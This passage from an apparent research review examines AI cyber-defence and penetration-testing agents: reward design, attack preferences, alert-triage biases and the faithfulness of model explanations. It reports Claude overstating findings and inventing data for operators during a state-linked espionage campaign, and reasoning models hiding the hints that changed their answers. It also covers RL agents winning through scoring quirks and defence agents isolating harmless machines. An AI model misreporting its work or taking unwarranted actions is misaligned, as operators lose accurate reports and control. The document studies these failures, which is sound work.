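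Agents trained on the sparse reward kept the attacker among the office computers, where most security teams would want it contained. Agents trained on CAGE's own reward let it reach the servers and then repeatedly removed it, nearly always before it could disrupt the factory. This fits the exchange rates, under which a restore makes up for its penalty much sooner on a server than on an office computer.

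The sparse agents may have had the worse tail because they earn a reward only while the attacker is contained. Once the attacker has broken out, they earn zero whether or not the factory is running. Bates and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have explored enough in training, which better tuning might fix. They also suggest that the surest way to protect the factory server may be to sacrifice the company servers and keep the attacker busy there, a strategy they consider untenable on a real network.

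A factory owner could reasonably prefer CAGE's reward, because disruptions were about nine times as common with the sparse reward. The ground-truth score cannot settle which reward is better, because it counts an office computer and the factory server as one machine each, which is also a value judgement and one that few owners would share. Under CAGE's own formula, agents trained with the sparse reward had a better median score per step (−0.97 against −1.09) but a worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99), as expected of agents that usually do well and occasionally do terribly.

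Bates and colleagues recommend sparse, goal-aligned rewards as the default, though they do not claim these are always better. They also say that agents trained with sparse rewards restore machines more sparingly. Total restores did fall, from about 86 per game to 66, but restores of office computers nearly quadrupled.

### An attacker who chooses the moment

Training also gives an agent habits that suit the opponents it practised against. In Yawning Titan, agents trained on the sparse positive reward constantly restored machines when the attacker moved first in each step. When the defender moved first, they placed decoys in 99% of steps and rarely restored anything. The two cases used the same reward and networks and differed only in turn order. Such habits make sense against the opponent the agent trained with, but they become biases when the opponent changes.

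Real attackers do not take turns. To reflect this a little better, the researchers also trained and tested agents with a "random" order, in which the side that moves first switches every step and chance decides which side starts. The attacker therefore sometimes moves twice before the defender can reply.

On a network of 50 machines, the random order made most results much worse. The average number of compromised machines rose from 0.90 to 26.98 with the sparse positive reward and from 10.05 to 31.44 with the complex one. The sparse positive-negative reward did best, but an average of 18.04 machines, more than a third of the network, were still compromised. These agents had trained under the random order, so unfamiliarity with it does not explain the losses.

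An agent can still learn a good defence under the random order. The best agent trained on the sparse positive reward averaged 0.94 compromised machines, while the best trained on the complex reward averaged 27.34. The learning algorithm also matters. Under the same order, agents trained on the sparse positive reward with DQN scored 1.42 on average across all network sizes, against 6.91 for those trained with PPO. Uncertain timing therefore makes a good defence much harder to learn, and a developer who trains only one agent may easily get a bad one.

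An attacker who chooses when to move should be even harder to defend against. It could wait until the defender is busy with a slow restore and then move twice, whereas the gym's random order follows a regular pattern after the first step. Bates and colleagues did not test agents trained under one order against another, but the agents' habits give some idea of the likely result, since an agent that has learned to place decoys and almost never restores has little practice at removing an intruder who gets past them. A score of 0.90 under a fixed order is therefore very little evidence of how the agent would cope with an attacker who controls the timing.

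The attacker's route can hide a bias in the same way. CAGE's formula deducts only 0.1 points for a compromised ordinary computer in the factory's part of the network, the same as for an office computer, even though the factory computer is fewer steps from the factory server. This does no harm while the simulated attacker doesn't go through those computers, but an agent trained this way would undervalue them if a different attacker did. An unfamiliar network can also expose such biases, and an adversary who can tamper with the training can plant them deliberately.

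### Favourite techniques in language-model agents

A language-model agent learns habits from text that its developers may never have examined. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) speculates that models do well at hacking because much of the work is pattern-matching and their training data include technical blogs, incident reports and walk-throughs of practice challenges. If that is right, agents probably favour the techniques people like to write about. Walk-throughs normally describe the route that worked and omit most of those that failed.

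Few published studies measure such preferences, and they cover models older than the ones that solved Zero Energy. The most direct is *CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026), which let five agents attack three deliberately weak or outdated web applications. The researchers recorded the agents' web traffic and sorted each attack attempt into one of ten families, so the results do not depend on what the agents said they were doing. The agents chose their own methods in 180 sessions, under four versions of the instructions.

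| Agent | Most-used family | Share of its attempts | Success rate in that family | Families tried per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Information disclosure | 25.3% | 44.3% | 7.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Database injection | 23.9% | 29.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Login bypass | 21.6% | 20.8% | 7.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | Information disclosure | 31.5% | 22.1% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Database injection | 22.7% | 22.8% | 3.1 |

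No agent succeeded most often with the type of attack it tried most. GLM-5.1, for example, succeeded in 20.8 per cent of its attempts to bypass a login and 49.1 per cent of its attempts at database injection. The agents' preferences were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify an agent from its mix of attacks 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing.

Gemini seems to have fixated on different families in different sessions. In an average session, it put two-thirds of its attempts into a single family, but its most-used family overall accounted for less than a quarter of its attempts. If an agent also commits too early, as Deng and colleagues observed, it can spend most of the run on whatever it happens to try first.

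A low success rate per attempt does not prove that these preferences are unjustified. Some techniques need many tries before one works, and looking for exposed information can help with later attacks even when most requests find nothing. The mix of attacks also depended more on the application than on the agent. Lim and colleagues measured how far two mixes differ on a scale where zero means identical. The same agent's mix differed by 0.217 on average between applications, while different agents' overall mixes differed by 0.054. On one popular training application full of textbook flaws, the agents behaved much alike. Lim and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the differences that remain between agents on a given target.

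In another 450 sessions, the researchers told the agents which family to concentrate on. Agents followed this instruction more closely when they already favoured the family (a rank correlation of 0.53), a pattern the researchers call bias momentum. Their past success with the family did not predict compliance. Some of the correlation may arise because both experiments used the same applications, and a family with few openings would attract few attempts with or without the instruction. All five agents had lower average success rates when steered, by between 0.8 and 13.6 percentage points. Because compliance varies, a client who asks for a test of the login system should check how much of the agent's effort went there.

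There is also a little evidence on which services agents attack first. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports 100 runs for each of four models against one machine with three weak services. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file-transfer service first in 82 per cent of runs and qwen2.5-coder in 63 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite attacked the web application first. The instructions listed the web application first and file transfer last, so Claude and Gemini may simply have followed the list. File transfer was also easy to exploit, so the other two models' preference for it is hard to call a mistake.

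Neither study identifies where the preferences come from, but wording is one plausible influence. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) tested how general-purpose models choose between "skills", packaged instructions that an agent can load for a task. When two skills did the same job, all four models tended to choose the one described in more assertive or reassuring language, and two did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Cyber agents may have the same weakness when choosing between tools, but the experiment did not test any.

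### Verdicts that lean

Defence agents often have to decide whether an alert is a real attack. The evidence for bias is stronger here because testers know the right answer, but the direction of the bias varies. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-4o-mini tended to treat alerts as genuine, recognising only 32 of 50 false alarms in one dataset and 14 of 30 in another. GPT-5 recognised nearly all of them. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) had several models examine possible malware and found no common policy among them for clearing, flagging or escalating files.

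The way developers organise an agent's work can bias its decisions even when the model stays the same. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 in five common agent designs, giving each the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or pass it to a human analyst. Every design dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts.

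Much of the bias came from agents treating an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design, which searches repeatedly and uses each result to plan the next search, dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3 per cent when at least one returned something. An empty search may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Across the five designs, agents that had found no records correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly dismissed 211 attacks. That makes 82 per cent of those dismissals correct, but 82 per cent of all the alerts were harmless, so the empty searches were almost useless for identifying harmless alerts.

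This habit is easy to miss in everyday use. Attacks make up a much smaller share of real security teams' alerts than of the alerts in this test, so an agent that dismisses every alert it can't find records for will look right nearly all the time.

Asking the agent to check its own work made its decisions worse overall. In one design, self-review corrected 16 decisions and spoiled 79, mostly by turning dismissals into false alarms. In another, it corrected 25 and spoiled 132, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. With the same model and alerts, the first design biased the agent toward raising alarms and the second toward dismissing alerts.

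Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or has searched thoroughly enough. A separate language model makes the final decision. The system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the five earlier designs. The test was narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, but the system also caught 95 per cent of the attack alerts in a smaller and more varied scenario. For four of the seven attack alerts it missed in the main test, at least one of its searches had returned no results.

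## What does opacity hide, and can an agent's explanations be trusted?

Researchers found the biases described above by counting an agent's actions over many runs. An operator with a minute to decide whether a defence agent should disconnect a server cannot do that, and needs to know why the agent chose that action in this case. Opacity hides the reason in different ways depending on how the agent works.

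A reinforcement-learning agent gives no reasons for its actions. Training produces a neural network that uses a long list of numbers to turn each observation into an action, and nobody can read a rule such as "restore servers first" from those numbers. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that without an explanation, operators cannot predict what the agent will do next or improve it after a mistake.

A language-model agent gives reasons for its actions in fluent English, but it generates them the same way it generates the rest of its text. Happe and colleagues warn that a model may make up the reasoning for an action after taking it.

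Language-model agents also vary from run to run, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. An investigator who reruns an agent after an accident may not see the fault again, whereas a conventional scanner would probably repeat it. The provider may also have upgraded the model in the meantime. *MARS* (2026) offers a partial remedy for malware analysis. A language model lists its claims about a file, and a fixed rule outside the model turns them into a score. Anyone can recompute the score from the saved claims, but a new call to the model may produce different claims.

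### Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent

Since nobody can read the agent's neural network directly, most explanation methods change what the agent sees and measure the effect. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied two such methods to agents they had trained on the CAGE Challenge 2 network. The basic observation has 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines. For each machine, two bits show whether the attacker has scanned or exploited it, and two show the attacker's level of access. Some agents also received a signal showing whether their last action had worked.

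The simpler method is ablation:

1. Run the trained agent normally and record its average score.
2. Hide one group of inputs, such as the access levels, and run it again.
3. Treat the drop in score as a measure of how much the agent relied on those inputs.

The agent trained against the attacker that explores the network averaged −17.71 over 100 steps. Hiding the scan information lowered this to −44.70, and hiding the access levels lowered it to −781.23.

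The other method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs:

Shapley value of an input = average change in the output when that input is added, over every order of adding the inputs

Suppose an agent's preference for restoring a machine is 0.1 when it knows nothing, 0.2 when it knows only about a scan, 0.5 when it knows only the attacker's access level, and 0.8 when it knows both. Adding the access level raises the preference by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.5. Adding the scan raises the preference by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

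SHAP also ranked access levels first and scans second for all the agents. Foley and colleagues wanted to check that the agents were defending the network and not exploiting a quirk of the scoring. They took the importance of access levels as a sign that the agents had learned to remove attackers.

That conclusion is probably right, but it reveals little about how well the agents chose between the ways of removing one. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, examined the challenge entry from the same team, Mindrake, and the winning entry from Cardiff University. They recorded the true state of every machine before each of the defender's moves and matched each action to its effect.

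About 65 to 70 per cent of restores were used on machines where the attacker had only ordinary user access, and where the remove action would have worked just as well without the one-point penalty. Removals made up about 56 per cent of the Cardiff agent's actions, but fewer than one in 200 of them were used on a machine where they could do any good. The agent still won because the game doesn't penalise useless removals.

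An agent that restores machines needlessly and one that restores them wisely could both rely heavily on access levels, so a ranking of inputs cannot distinguish them. Some of the restores may also have been sensible precautions. The defender had to guess the attacker's true access level, which Claypoole and colleagues knew, and a failed removal could have let the attacker take full control. A tester could learn more by changing only the reported access level and seeing whether the agent switches from restoring to removing.

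Another weakness of ablation is that hiding every access level puts the agent in a situation it never met in training, so part of the fall to −781.23 may come from the unfamiliar situation rather than the missing information. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that most explanation methods in security explain single predictions after the fact, while a defence agent makes a series of choices. It proposes using an explanation score during training and again when deciding whether to allow an action.

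### Does written reasoning match the decision?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. An unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible, or even lead to the right answer. To test faithfulness, researchers often plant a hint that changes a model's answer and then check whether the hint appears in its explanation.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or a clue in the question's metadata. Young looked only at the cases where the hint changed the answer:

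faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Earlier tests by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. If cyber agents behave similarly, a client who reads only the final report will miss many influences that the working notes would reveal.

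These percentages depend on who or what judges the reasoning. Three automatic methods classified the same 10,276 cases and gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, barely better than chance.

Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it need not, and that searching for particular words can mislead. For example, a model might start from a suggested answer and then find a sound argument that settles the question. Either way, if a planted suggestion changed the verdict, a security team needs to know about it.

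*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) accepts that models' explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, but considers existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for them. It also warns against drawing conclusions from a single run, since the explanation can change between runs.

None of these experiments involved an agent working on a network, and Young tested none of the leading closed models. Evidence from security work is more mixed. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared models' explanations of attacks with ground truth and gave them average scores of 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task. But it scored only explanations of attacks that the models had correctly detected. A good score shows that the model described the attack accurately, which is useful to an analyst, but not how the model detected it.

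### Claude's false findings in the espionage campaign

The best-known case of an agent misreporting its work outside a test is the autonomous attack of September 2025 mentioned earlier, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from mapping networks and testing stolen passwords to sorting the data it took.

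Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally invented data. It reported obtaining login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators did not spend long on each review. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a person took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the next step. Claude also wrote the running notes that let one operator take over from another, so a false finding could pass to someone who had not seen the original work.

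Anthropic does not give a rate for these false claims or explain what caused them. Claude may have misread a server's reply in some cases and made up a result in others. Anthropic's account is still valuable because it shows an agent making false claims to its own operators during real intrusions. This matches the audit in which only 69 of 132 reported successes were valid.

### Explanations when the evidence is false

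Opacity does most harm when an adversary has tampered with what the agent sees, because the explanation for a manipulated choice can look just like the explanation for a sound one. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested this by giving language models corrupted results from security tools and asking them to identify the type of attack in network traffic. Models without extra checks mostly counted how many tools agreed. When they followed the corrupted evidence, 95 per cent of their explanations cited that count, which the corruption had changed. Those explanations may well have accurately described how the models decided, but they would still have reassured an operator about a wrong answer.

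The researchers also built a system with an independent check that compared the traffic with known examples. In 307 cases the model adopted the corrupted answer even though this check pointed to the correct one. In 88 per cent of those cases, the model's explanation cited the check as support for the wrong answer. An analyst could have caught the mistake by opening the check's output, but the explanation gave no reason to do so.

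People who cannot tell good advice from bad may accept advice too often. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with 167 security analysts and a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails. Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without help, and another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts with wrong ones and gave each a plausible justification.

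| Email and agent's verdict | Result measured | With the agent's verdict | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Analyst flags it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Analyst clears it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Analyst flags it | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Analyst clears it | 46% | 17% |

The small differences in the rows for flagged emails could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that analysts simply accepted the agent's alarms. The agent had much more effect when it cleared an email. Analysts then became less suspicious of the email, whether or not the agent was right, which reduced false alarms and nearly tripled the share of dangerous emails they missed.

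Bono had told the analysts that 95 per cent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so it was reasonable to agree with most of them. The order of the queue may also have contributed, because the analysts who had the agent's help saw all the flagged emails first. Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts don't need to review the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it and could spend the time better elsewhere. But under that policy they would catch none of the emails the agent wrongly clears, while the analysts in the experiment still caught 54 per cent.

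People can also distrust a machine too much. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students assessed reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center and tended to disagree with a recommendation when the researchers attributed it to AI. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could push people in a simulated security centre towards either over-reliance or lasting scepticism. These studies used different people and tasks, so they don't establish which error is more common. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there have been few experiments on how such signals affect analysts' decisions.

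More explanation will not necessarily help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. It also reports that people rely less on AI when they must make their own decision before seeing its recommendation.

Ease of checking mattered in a working security centre too. Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months at a university's centre and built an agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports. At the analysts' suggestion, the agent attached a screenshot of each lookup so that they could see the source. Analysts reused its output in more than 90 per cent of cases, which shows that they trusted the agent but doesn't measure how often that trust was justified. The agent could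 only read information, so a mistaken investigation could not by itself disconnect anything.

### Testing explanations before deployment

Testers can catch false reports by checking them against ground truth. They can also remove the flaw an attack agent is supposed to exploit. If the agent still reports breaking in through that flaw, the report is false, however convincing it sounds.

An agent can also give a true reason that had nothing to do with its decision. To detect this, testers need to change the input and see whether the decision changes. Removing the evidence of an intruder should affect whether a defence agent isolates a machine, but changing the machine's name normally should not. Testers have to run each version several times with a language-model agent, because its choice might change even when the input stays the same.

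*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) applies this idea to a model that looks for attacks in industrial traffic. After the model gives its verdict, the researchers ask it in a second request to copy out the evidence. They then run the model on that evidence alone, and again on everything else. They also ask for one small edit that should reverse the verdict, so a tester can make the edit and check whether it does.

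*PROVEX* (2025) puts numbers on a similar test for an intrusion detector that uses a graph of linked events:

comprehensiveness = original probability − probability without the cited evidence

sufficiency = original probability − probability with only the cited evidence

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest that an explanation identified the evidence that mattered to the detector. *PROVEX* reports 0.82 and 0.15, respectively. If the detector originally gave an attack a probability of 0.95, for instance, these figures would mean that the probability fell to 0.13 without the cited evidence and to 0.80 with only that evidence. The scores measure whether the explanation is faithful to the detector. The detector may still have relied on the wrong evidence, and a faithful explanation can reveal that.

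Testers can also ask operators to predict the agent's next action, with and without its explanations. Raw accuracy would be misleading, because someone who answered "remove" every time would be right about 56 per cent of the time with the Cardiff agent. A fairer score subtracts what such a guess would achieve:

prediction skill = (accuracy − accuracy of the best constant guess) / (1 − accuracy of the best constant guess)

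An operator who predicted 78 per cent of that agent's actions would score (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.5. The test should include manipulated evidence as well as ordinary cases, because an explanation that helps operators predict routine actions may not help them when someone is deceiving the agent.

### Is tested behaviour enough?

If an agent performs well, one could reasonably ask why anyone needs its explanations. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates defensive measures entirely by their effects. Its language-model agents propose changes to an emulated company network, and the system then replays the original attack and checks that ordinary connections still work. This shows whether a firewall rule stopped the attack, even if nobody knows why an agent suggested it. In 46.7 per cent of attempts, the proposed change hindered the attack without breaking those connections,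 compared with 10.7 per cent for a single agent working alone.

Claypoole and colleagues learned more about wasted actions by recording what the agents did than Foley and colleagues could learn from how important each input was to the agents. This is a strong argument for giving behaviour more weight than explanations when deciding whether to deploy an agent, and a persuasive explanation should never make up for a failed test.

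But a replay covers only the attack it repeats. Frydman and colleagues exclude adversaries who change their plans in response to the defence, and a rule that stops a scripted attack may depend on a detail that a real attacker would change. An explanation can help testers choose which detail to vary next. Operators also have to judge decisions on the live network, where they have no ground truth for comparison.

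Written reasoning can help with that judgement even when it is incomplete. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't perfectly match the model's internal computation. If an agent writes that it plans to delete a security log, an operator has good reason to stop it. The operator learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing alarming, because the models in Young's tests often left out what had changed their answers.

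## Why do defence agents act against the wrong machines and accounts?

Suppose the hospital's defence agent receives an alert that the appointment server has contacted a domain linked to malware. Isolating the server at once might stop a theft of patient records, but if the alert is false, it would needlessly lock the reception desks out of their appointments. Reading more logs first might show whether the alert is correct, but it would also give a real intruder extra minutes to act.

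The right choice depends on how strong the evidence is, how far the agent can trust its source, what the server does for the hospital, and whether wrongly isolating the server would do more harm than waiting. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, lists similar factors, including how critical the machine is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover. It tells responders to verify that an incident has happened before estimating its severity, and notes that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal work.

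### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare compared with harmless activity, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. It flags 99 per cent of the real ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

real alerts flagged = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

harmless alerts flagged = 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

share of alarms that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) = 9 per cent

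An agent that isolated a machine after every alarm would be wrong roughly ten times for each time it was right. People who hear "99 per cent accurate" tend to expect most of its actions to be right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusive record could flag only one harmless record in 100,000. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that caught just 70 per cent of intrusive records would still produce alarms that were real 58 per cent of the time. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. In the example with 10,000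 alerts, perfect detection would raise that share only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent.

A second check can help just as much. If the agent tests each alarm again with an equally accurate and fully independent method, about 9.8 real alarms and 1 false one remain, so 91 per cent are real. Independence is hard to get in practice. For example, an administrator's remote maintenance session might set off both checks, or an attacker may have written the log entry that the agent takes as confirmation.

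### How sure does the agent need to be?

The harm from a wrong action varies from machine to machine. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) assigned penalties to wrong actions in a test network of 37 virtual machines. An outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) and availability (keeping the machine usable).

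At each step, the defender pays a machine's confidentiality and integrity ratings if the attacker controls it. Shutting the machine down costs its availability rating, and isolating it from other parts of the network costs half that. If isolation reliably keeps the attacker out, it is worth its price when:

chance that the attacker would otherwise take the machine > (availability / 2) / (confidentiality + integrity)

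The payroll server has ratings of 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability, so the threshold is 2.5 / 7, or 36 per cent. It is 20 per cent for the web server, which the organisation can more easily do without, and 50 per cent for the file server. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real wouldn't justify isolating any machine on this network. The calculation leaves out the other machines an intruder could reach next, and including them would lower the thresholds.

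### OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests whether language-model agents show this kind of judgement. Each run simulates one incident through logs, alerts and emails. An attacker sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen login, moves to another machine, reaches valuable data and tries to send it out. The defence agent has 15 steps, and in each it can search the logs, open an email or alert, isolate a computer, block a domain, reset an account or submit its report. The attacker keeps advancing while the agent investigates.

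Each piece of evidence is labelled by trust level as untrusted, corroborated or verified. Every run also includes prompt injection, which is text planted to trick the agent into a harmful action. Scoring is based on the agent's actions, so it gets no containment credit for writing that it should isolate a machine. Every run contains a real attack, so the agent always has something to contain, and the difficulty is containing only that.

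Barnes uses four main measures:

- Containment rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes at least one containment action.
- False positive rate is the share of runs in which it takes at least one wrong containment action.
- Evidence-gated action rate (EGAR) is the share of containment actions that the agent takes after reading trusted evidence about the target.
- Time to first containment is the step at which the agent first contains something.

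An agent that isolates four computers after reading trusted logs about only one of them has an EGAR of 25 per cent. Isolating the right computer doesn't count towards EGAR if the agent didn't look it up first. OpenSec's false positive rate is a share of whole runs, while the 1 per cent in the base-rate example was a share of harmless alerts, so the two aren't comparable.

Barnes first ran four models 40 times each, then added four more in a companion post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). The first four rows below show the original models. The fourth column is the false positive rate divided by the containment rate.

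| Model | Runs with containment | Runs with a wrong action | Share of acting runs with a wrong action | EGAR | First containment (average step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
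| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 26.7% | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 |

Barnes reports that every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted, but that the original four models took containment action against something harmless in 45 to 82.5 per cent of runs. Barnes concludes that the models can detect threats but lack restraint, with Sonnet 4.5 a partial exception.

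### Restraint or inaction?

Sonnet 4.5's false positive rate is low in large part because it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 runs. In all 15, the attacker reached the final stage, trying to send data out. Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong action in 18 of the 25 runs in which it did act, or 72 per cent. The equivalent figures for the other three original models range from 70 to 83 per cent, and with so few runs the differences could easily be due to chance.

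Waiting longer to act evidently doesn't guarantee a better choice. The post rates Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as the most restrained models because both waited until about step 10, but Kimi made a wrong move in 18 of the 21 runs in which it acted. GPT-5.2 Codex acted by about step 4 and had the lowest share of such runs with a wrong move among the eight models.

An agent can look up a machine before acting on it and still take the wrong action. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest EGAR, which records whether the agent had read trusted evidence about a machine first, yet it took a wrong action in 37 of 40 runs. EGAR doesn't measure whether that evidence was a good reason to isolate the machine.

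An agent can take a wrong action in most runs even if most of its actions are correct. The post reports that GPT-5.2 took 0.45 wrong containment actions for every correct one, so roughly 31 per cent of its containment actions were wrong. The post's warning that such an agent "creates more incidents than it resolves" therefore goes too far. By the same calculation, about 44 per cent of Opus 4.6's containment actions were wrong, and about 17 per cent of GPT-5.2 Codex's.

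### Limits of the test

The 15-step deadline leaves little room for a careful investigation. An agent that waits until step 10 has used two-thirds of its time, while a real security team could often look up more than a dozen things before disconnecting a server. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Barnes's public leaderboard, also reports a limit of 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, per reply. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 answered without extra reasoning because Barnes didn't switch it on.

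The overall score also leaves some mistakes unpenalised. An agent gains a point for each correct containment action and loses half a point for each wrong one, but the leaderboard caps the loss at one point per type of action. After wrongly isolating two computers, an agent loses no more points for wrongly isolating others. It loses nothing for failing to contain the attack. Barnes left out that penalty to keep agents from earning good scores by containing everything, but says a later stage of training should include it.

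Barnes trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with this scoring. The trained model took containment actions in 75 per cent of runs and wrong ones in 70 per cent. Barnes compares these figures with Sonnet 4.5's but not with Qwen3-4B's before training, so it is unclear whether the training helped.

Results for the same models also changed a lot between versions of the study. The version dated 3 February 2026 gives false positive rates of 90 per cent for DeepSeek and 97 per cent for Gemini, compared with 65 and 57.5 per cent in the table above. Barnes found during development that models acted less readily when the evidence lacked realistic details about its source. The exact percentages may therefore depend heavily on the design of the incidents.

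Barnes set the thresholds for calling a model "calibrated" by looking at how other models behaved. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how often an experienced analyst would isolate the wrong machine under the same deadline.

### What agents leave in place

Because OpenSec has no penalty for missed containment, it is a poor measure of how thoroughly an agent deals with an attack. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 newer models. The researchers attacked ten cloud computers, saved a copy of each disk and gave the agents the copies along with the alerts. The agents had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan, but did not carry it out.

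No model found every problem and planned a fix for each one on any of the ten computers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4 per cent across finding problems and planning repairs. Every model was better at finding problems than at planning repairs, and GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, at 34.7 percentage points. The agents usually proposed the obvious first fix and left out the rest.

They also did worse on problems that no alert had flagged. On average, they found 75.4 per cent of intrusion entities, such as malicious programs, but only 58.8 per cent of persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder keep access after a clean-up. In the hospital, an agent might remove a malicious program but miss the scheduled task that reinstalls it overnight. Three language models graded the reports against checklists written by security experts, so the exact scores depend partly on the graders.

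An agent can cut off a harmless machine and still leave the intruder a way back in. An agent could score well by doing nothing if a test counted only wrong actions, or by disconnecting everything if it counted only the threats contained.

### Why the agents overreact

Barnes suggests that models act on habits from their training data. In the scenario, GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the machine that the attacker tends to move to next, and it blocked harmless billing and human-resources sites. It seemed to have learned that such targets matter in attacks and to have acted before checking whether they mattered in this one.

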